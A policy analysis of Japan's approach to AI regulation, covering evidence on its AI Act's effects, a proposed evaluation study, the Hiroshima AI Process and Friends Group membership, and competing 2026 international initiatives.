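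Japan's late start better explains the gain. AI use had much more room to grow among Japanese companies than among American ones, nine in ten of which already used it. AI models also became better at Asian languages, which Microsoft gives as one reason for faster growth in Asia. South Korea and Thailand also benefited from that improvement, regardless of their laws.

The Act has also had little time to work. The government adopted its first guideline and national plan under the Act in December 2025, and the ministry began its latest survey the following month. Few companies could have read the guideline, changed their plans and trained their staff by then.

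The reasons Japanese people give for not using AI suggest that regulation is a minor factor. Among those who did not use text-generating AI, 42.4% saw no need for it and 38.8% did not know how to use it, about twice the share in the United States or Germany. Only 10.4% mentioned worries about leaks, security or safety, a smaller share than in any of the other three countries. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, because neither lighter nor stricter rules would teach people how to use AI. Stricter rules might still matter to people who already use AI for trivial tasks but hesitate to trust it with important ones.

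More harm can also lead to stricter regulation. According to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks formed the background to the November 2026 bill outline. If governments legislate after a bad year, countries with strict laws will tend to be those that have suffered more attacks, and a simple comparison would make the laws look harmful. Japan's bill might also be wrongly credited if attacks fall after it passes because companies have repaired their VPNs.

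Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in the country in the spring of 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy turned to tools for getting round the block. This is good evidence about the effects of a sudden ban, but it is of little use for assessing Japan's choice between asking developers to test their models and requiring them to. None of the Japanese surveys and breach counts described above has as clean a comparison.

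### A study that could answer the question

The 2026 amendment plan could allow a better test, because it would place duties on some AI services in Japan but not others. Researchers could compare services just above the legal threshold with those just below it, before and after the law takes effect. They could then make the same comparison in a country whose rules did not change during the same period. If services above the threshold fell behind those below it only in Japan, the law would be the most likely reason.

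To measure AI use, the study could track how many months a new model takes to reach Japan after its first release abroad, and what share of companies build it into products for customers. The second measure should come from a random sample of companies instead of an online panel. Providers' usage records would be even better, if they agreed to share them.

To measure harm, the commission could add two items to its breach form. One would record whether investigators found signs that the attacker had used AI. The other would be a reference number shared by all reports of the same attack, so that an attack on a cloud service is counted only once. Researchers could then calculate confirmed attacks per million users of each service. They would need figures from at least two years before the law and three years after it, so they might not have useful results before about 2030.

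Perhaps fewer than ten services would be above the threshold, so one unusual company could distort the result. The disasters that the plan is meant to prevent are also too rare to count, so the study could instead measure how often outside testers, working in Japanese, get each service to help plan an attack.

Guidance would need a separate test. The ministries could offer 2,000 small companies free help with the AI Guidelines for Business, choose half by lottery to receive it first, and compare the two groups' AI use and incidents two years later. This would show whether guidance affects either, but not whether law works better than guidance.

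## How far have other countries followed Japan?

By August 2026, 69 countries and the European Union had declared support for the Hiroshima AI Process. This is broad support for texts less than three years old, but it doesn't show that these governments regulate AI differently because of Japan. Japan's influence could take four forms, each requiring different evidence.

| Form of influence | What would prove it |
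|---|---|
| Countries sign up | A membership list, and signs that members take part |
| Other texts borrow the wording | A distinctive phrase or list that appeared in the Hiroshima texts first, or a drafter who credits them |
| National laws change | Lawmakers who adopt, drop or reshape a rule and give Hiroshima as a reason |
| Developers act differently | A safety practice that a developer adopts after accepting the code and that no law required |

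The evidence of Japan's influence is clear for membership, fair for the wording of other texts, and much weaker for laws and developers.

### Who has joined

The Friends Group began on 2 May 2024. KrASIA's *Japan PM vows to lead international AI rules with new framework* (2024) reports that Prime Minister Kishida pledged that day to take the lead on global rules for generative AI, in a speech to an OECD ministerial meeting that Japan was chairing. By October 2025 the group had 57 countries and one region as members, and 26 companies and other organisations as partners, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues reported the same membership and 27 partners. The latest totals are 70 members in August 2026 and 52 partners in October, according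 to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026).

Joining the group commits a government to very little. The communications ministry's *Supporters* page defines it as "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit" of the Hiroshima process. Members do not have to pass a law, apply the Hiroshima code or persuade their companies to report.

Membership has grown faster than participation. About 40 members attended the group's first in-person meeting, in Tokyo in February 2025, according to March 2025 slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Only 34 of the 66 members attended the second, in March 2026, and nine of those sent ministers, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). An absence doesn't prove a lack of interest, because small governments have many AI meetings to choose from and most are far from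 Tokyo. Still, the number of active members is probably closer to half the total than to all 66.

At the March meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) agreed a voluntary action plan for the following year. Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt are the only governments it lists as project leaders. Companies, international bodies and non-profits lead the rest, and some contributed work they were already doing. The telecoms group KDDI, for example, offered its existing website on AI security. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, which joined at the start, describes the meeting as a chance to share experience, good practice and problems. Such exchanges are useful, but they fall far short of the global rules that Kishida had in mind.

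### Borrowed wording

The strongest example of borrowing is the list of risks in the EU's AI Act, which closely follows the G7's Hiroshima code. But the code itself drew on European and American work, so the similarity shows that the code influenced the Act but is much weaker evidence of Japan's own role in shaping the code.

Japan has a better claim to some influence on the OECD. In 2016 Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister and now prime minister, proposed eight principles for AI research to the G7: transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. Yoshinaga writes that the OECD's 2019 AI principles reflected them, though the source she cites is a report from Takaichi's former ministry. Most of the eight are so general that another government could easily have thought of them. Controllability is more distinctive, but it is not among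 the ten principles in Japan's own AI Guidelines for Business, and Yoshinaga suggests reviving it.

Shared wording is weak evidence that other countries have followed Japan. The words "safe, secure, and trustworthy" appear in both the Hiroshima texts and the title of the UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI. But the United States led the work on that resolution, and the White House had used the phrase in July 2023, three months before the G7 published its code.

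In Southeast Asia, the work so far is on comparing existing guidance. Singapore's media and technology regulator plans to work with Japan's communications ministry on a "mapping" between the Hiroshima code and the expanded AI guide of ASEAN, the region's intergovernmental association. The mapping would show which parts of the two texts correspond, so a company that already follows one could see what the other adds. This would save companies some work, but it would not change either text. If ASEAN then revised its guide to close a gap found through the mapping, that would be stronger evidence of Japan's influence.

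### National laws

Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on what governments have written into their rules. Of the 20 jurisdictions they compared, 16 had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied. But none outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Where these governments dealt with models directly, they mostly built their own ability to observe the models.

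This looks much like Japan's approach, but Japan may not have caused it. All 20 have to deal with models built elsewhere, by companies they can't license or tax. A government with so little leverage might well choose guidance even without Japan's example. To credit Japan, a researcher would need more specific evidence, such as a minister who dropped a planned duty and cited the Hiroshima code as the reason.

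Some governments, including South Korea's, have instead chosen statutes, and others are moving towards them. Schwab and her colleagues note that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members, and that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. Brazil also sent an observer to the Friends Group's meeting in March 2026, so a country can evidently be interested in the Hiroshima process and still want a law. Legislators who use the legal category of "general-purpose AI" are borrowing from the EU's AI Act, where the researchers say it originated.

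If a regulator accepted a Hiroshima report as evidence of compliance, that would be a clear sign of legal influence. Anthropic has asked Japan to accept the reports in this way, but the 2026 amendment plan leaves out the regular risk reports that a Hiroshima report could most easily replace. Japan will find it hard to persuade other governments to give Hiroshima reports legal weight before it does so at home. Trade and digital agreements that only welcome the Hiroshima process are further expressions of support. They would change what companies have to do if they required governments to accept each other's AI evaluations.

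### What developers do

No study has shown that the Hiroshima questionnaire made a model safer, and even the influence of binding law on developers is hard to establish. Schwab and her colleagues describe a dispute over whether EU law changes what developers do outside Europe. One view is that it mostly doesn't, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to European customers. The other is that it does, because the measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a different model for each market would cost too much, so developers sell the European version everywhere.

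Neither argument does much to support the Hiroshima code. It mainly produces documentation, the part a developer can most easily vary, and nothing in the code forces a change to the model.

Japan may have a more direct route to influence through Japan AISI. The institute signed a cooperation agreement with OpenAI in May 2026, seven months after its agreement with Anthropic, according to its *活動(International)*. It has also taken part in joint tests with its foreign counterparts. If Japanese testers found a dangerous answer that appeared only in Japanese, and the developer fixed it before release, Japan would have changed a product without a law, which would be better evidence of influence than another 20 published questionnaires.

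### How Japan works

Japan has mostly worked through institutions that other countries already trust. In the G7, it looked for a text that could satisfy both the United States, which has no general AI statute, and the EU, which has a strict one. The United States stayed in the process under President Trump, so it has lasted better than one might have expected. In May 2026, the G7's digital ministers commended the revised questionnaire and recognised it as "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to AI risk more coherent (G7, 2026).

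Putting the OECD in charge of the questionnaire also protected it when the G7 presidency passed to another country. Italy and Canada continued the work during their presidencies, so it did not depend on Japanese officials. But under this arrangement Japan has less control over the result and can claim less credit for it.

Japan reaches poorer countries through training. The World Bank and Japan's communications ministry plan AI Academy courses in Japan for Friends Group members, on subjects such as skills, infrastructure and AI for local languages. Japan's aid agency, JICA, ran an online AI course for developing countries in 2025 and planned to expand it in 2026. Thailand and the OECD planned a workshop to try out a policy toolkit and gather Southeast Asian views on how to align it with the Hiroshima process. Japan also has commercial reasons for this work. 春夏冬 reports that Japan promotes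 its industry-specific AI and robotics to ASEAN.

An official who learns about AI risk from Japanese materials may draw on them years later when drafting a law. This is probably Japan's most promising route to lasting influence, but also the slowest. To find out whether it worked, someone would have to track what the officials went on to write, rather than count how many were trained.

### A common language or an easy promise

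The best argument for Japan's method is that governments with very different laws need a common language for AI risk, and most of them will accept only a voluntary text. Yoshinaga calls the expected result "incremental convergence". Bogen and her colleagues criticise the reports for being hard to compare, but still think the Hiroshima process is unusually well placed to build agreement on how to reduce risks.

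The history of a binding alternative, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, gives the argument some support. Eleven countries from outside the Council helped negotiate the treaty. None was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia, according to research that Schwab and her colleagues cite. The Friends Group, by contrast, includes Egypt, Cambodia, Malaysia and Indonesia.

A common forum could matter even more after a disaster. Schwab and her colleagues summarise an argument from Chatham House, a London think tank, that real coordination on AI will become possible only after a cross-border crisis, and only where there are existing institutions to build on. If so, the Friends Group could be worth having even if it achieves little before then, because governments would already know whom to call and what to ask for.

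However, so many governments may have agreed because Japan asked for so little. The EU could join without loosening its AI law, and a country with no AI law could join without writing one. Since members could keep their existing policies, their signatures are almost no evidence that the agreement changed those policies.

The doubt currently seems stronger than the claim. Governments share a list of dangers and a set of headings, which has some value, but not a standard. Two regulators could read the same Hiroshima report and disagree about whether the remaining risk was "unreasonable", because the G7 never defined the word. The mapping work with ASEAN and the tick boxes in the new questionnaire could make the language more precise. So could agreed tests, if governments were willing to accept each other's results.

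### The G7 and its rivals in 2026

Governments spent much of autumn 2026 discussing the most capable models, and Japan's framework was part of those discussions. On 20 October, G7 digital ministers met online under French chairmanship. According to 春夏冬's summary of the chair's statement, France listed cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control among the risks. Ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release, and the need to share information about risks and incidents.

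France proposed using existing work, including the Hiroshima questionnaire and the work of the OECD, standards bodies and the international network of AI testing institutes. It also raised the option of a high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate channels for digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to cooperate on risk assessment, use the Friends Group to spread G7 values, and work jointly with developing countries on trustworthy AI.

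春夏冬 thinks building on existing work benefits Japan by avoiding a contest over who leads a new body. But that contest may come anyway. In September, Canada's AI minister said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

On 9 November, Takaichi attended a French-hosted meeting on AI security and called for more international cooperation. She did not sign the meeting's final declaration (Ziegler, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, 2026). France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed that day (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and one Japanese company, Sakana AI, also signed.

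The signatories credited the Hiroshima process with helping to lay the groundwork, but their commitments go further. They promised to publish evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. The declaration is still open to new signatures, and Japan's absence doesn't prove that it objects to the content, since most of the G7 didn't sign either. Still, staying outside an agreement that builds on its own Hiroshima process is awkward for a country that wants to lead on AI rules.

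Two other efforts compete with the Hiroshima code for the same companies and governments. In one, six companies agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Like the Hiroshima code, these commitments are voluntary, but they include a deadline and outside auditors, which the code mostly lacks. The six include Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Neither Meta nor xAI had filed a Hiroshima report in the first round. A government with power over a company's home market can evidently persuade it to make commitments when a G7 request did not.

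Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue its proposed "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Unlike the G7, the G20 includes China, so the compact could bring in developers that the Hiroshima process is unlikely to reach, but it would also be harder to agree on.

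Japan hopes to regain some initiative by hosting an AI summit. Britain, South Korea, France and India have already hosted or co-hosted one, according to the *Economic Diplomacy* page of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In July 2026 Takaichi told the minister then in charge of AI strategy to arrange a summit in Japan soon with the countries concerned, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Four months later, that minister's successor, Toshiharu Furukawa, still described an early summit as an aim.

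The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and could keep the Hiroshima process going or let it fade. At their June 2026 summit in Evian, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Other members may want this access more than a code, and if it comes with safety conditions, those conditions may influence foreign governments more than the Hiroshima code has.

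### Influence in the other direction

Japan is also learning from governments that chose binding law. In papers for the working group's first meeting, Japanese officials compared the computing thresholds used by the EU and California as examples of how to decide which models a law covers, 日本時事新聞 reported. The officials said the reason for the review was the danger to people's lives from misuse or unexpected behaviour of AI, and they have not presented foreign laws as the reason to legislate.

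Foreign influence is clearer in the 2024 proposal behind much of the plan. The proposal starts from companies' promises to the US government and reflects a fear that Japan would hear about an emergency late. This influence differs from persuasion because it comes from other governments' power to demand information, whatever Japan thinks of their laws.

Other countries could still adopt Japan's 2026 amendment plan. Many members of the Friends Group, like Japan, have few developers of their own and depend heavily on foreign models. A law that leaves most companies under guidance and puts duties on only a few powerful services would be easier for them to copy than the whole of the EU's AI Act. They would need enough users to matter to those services, which Japan has and Cambodia probably does not. Smaller countries might have to act together, which they could organise through the Friends Group.
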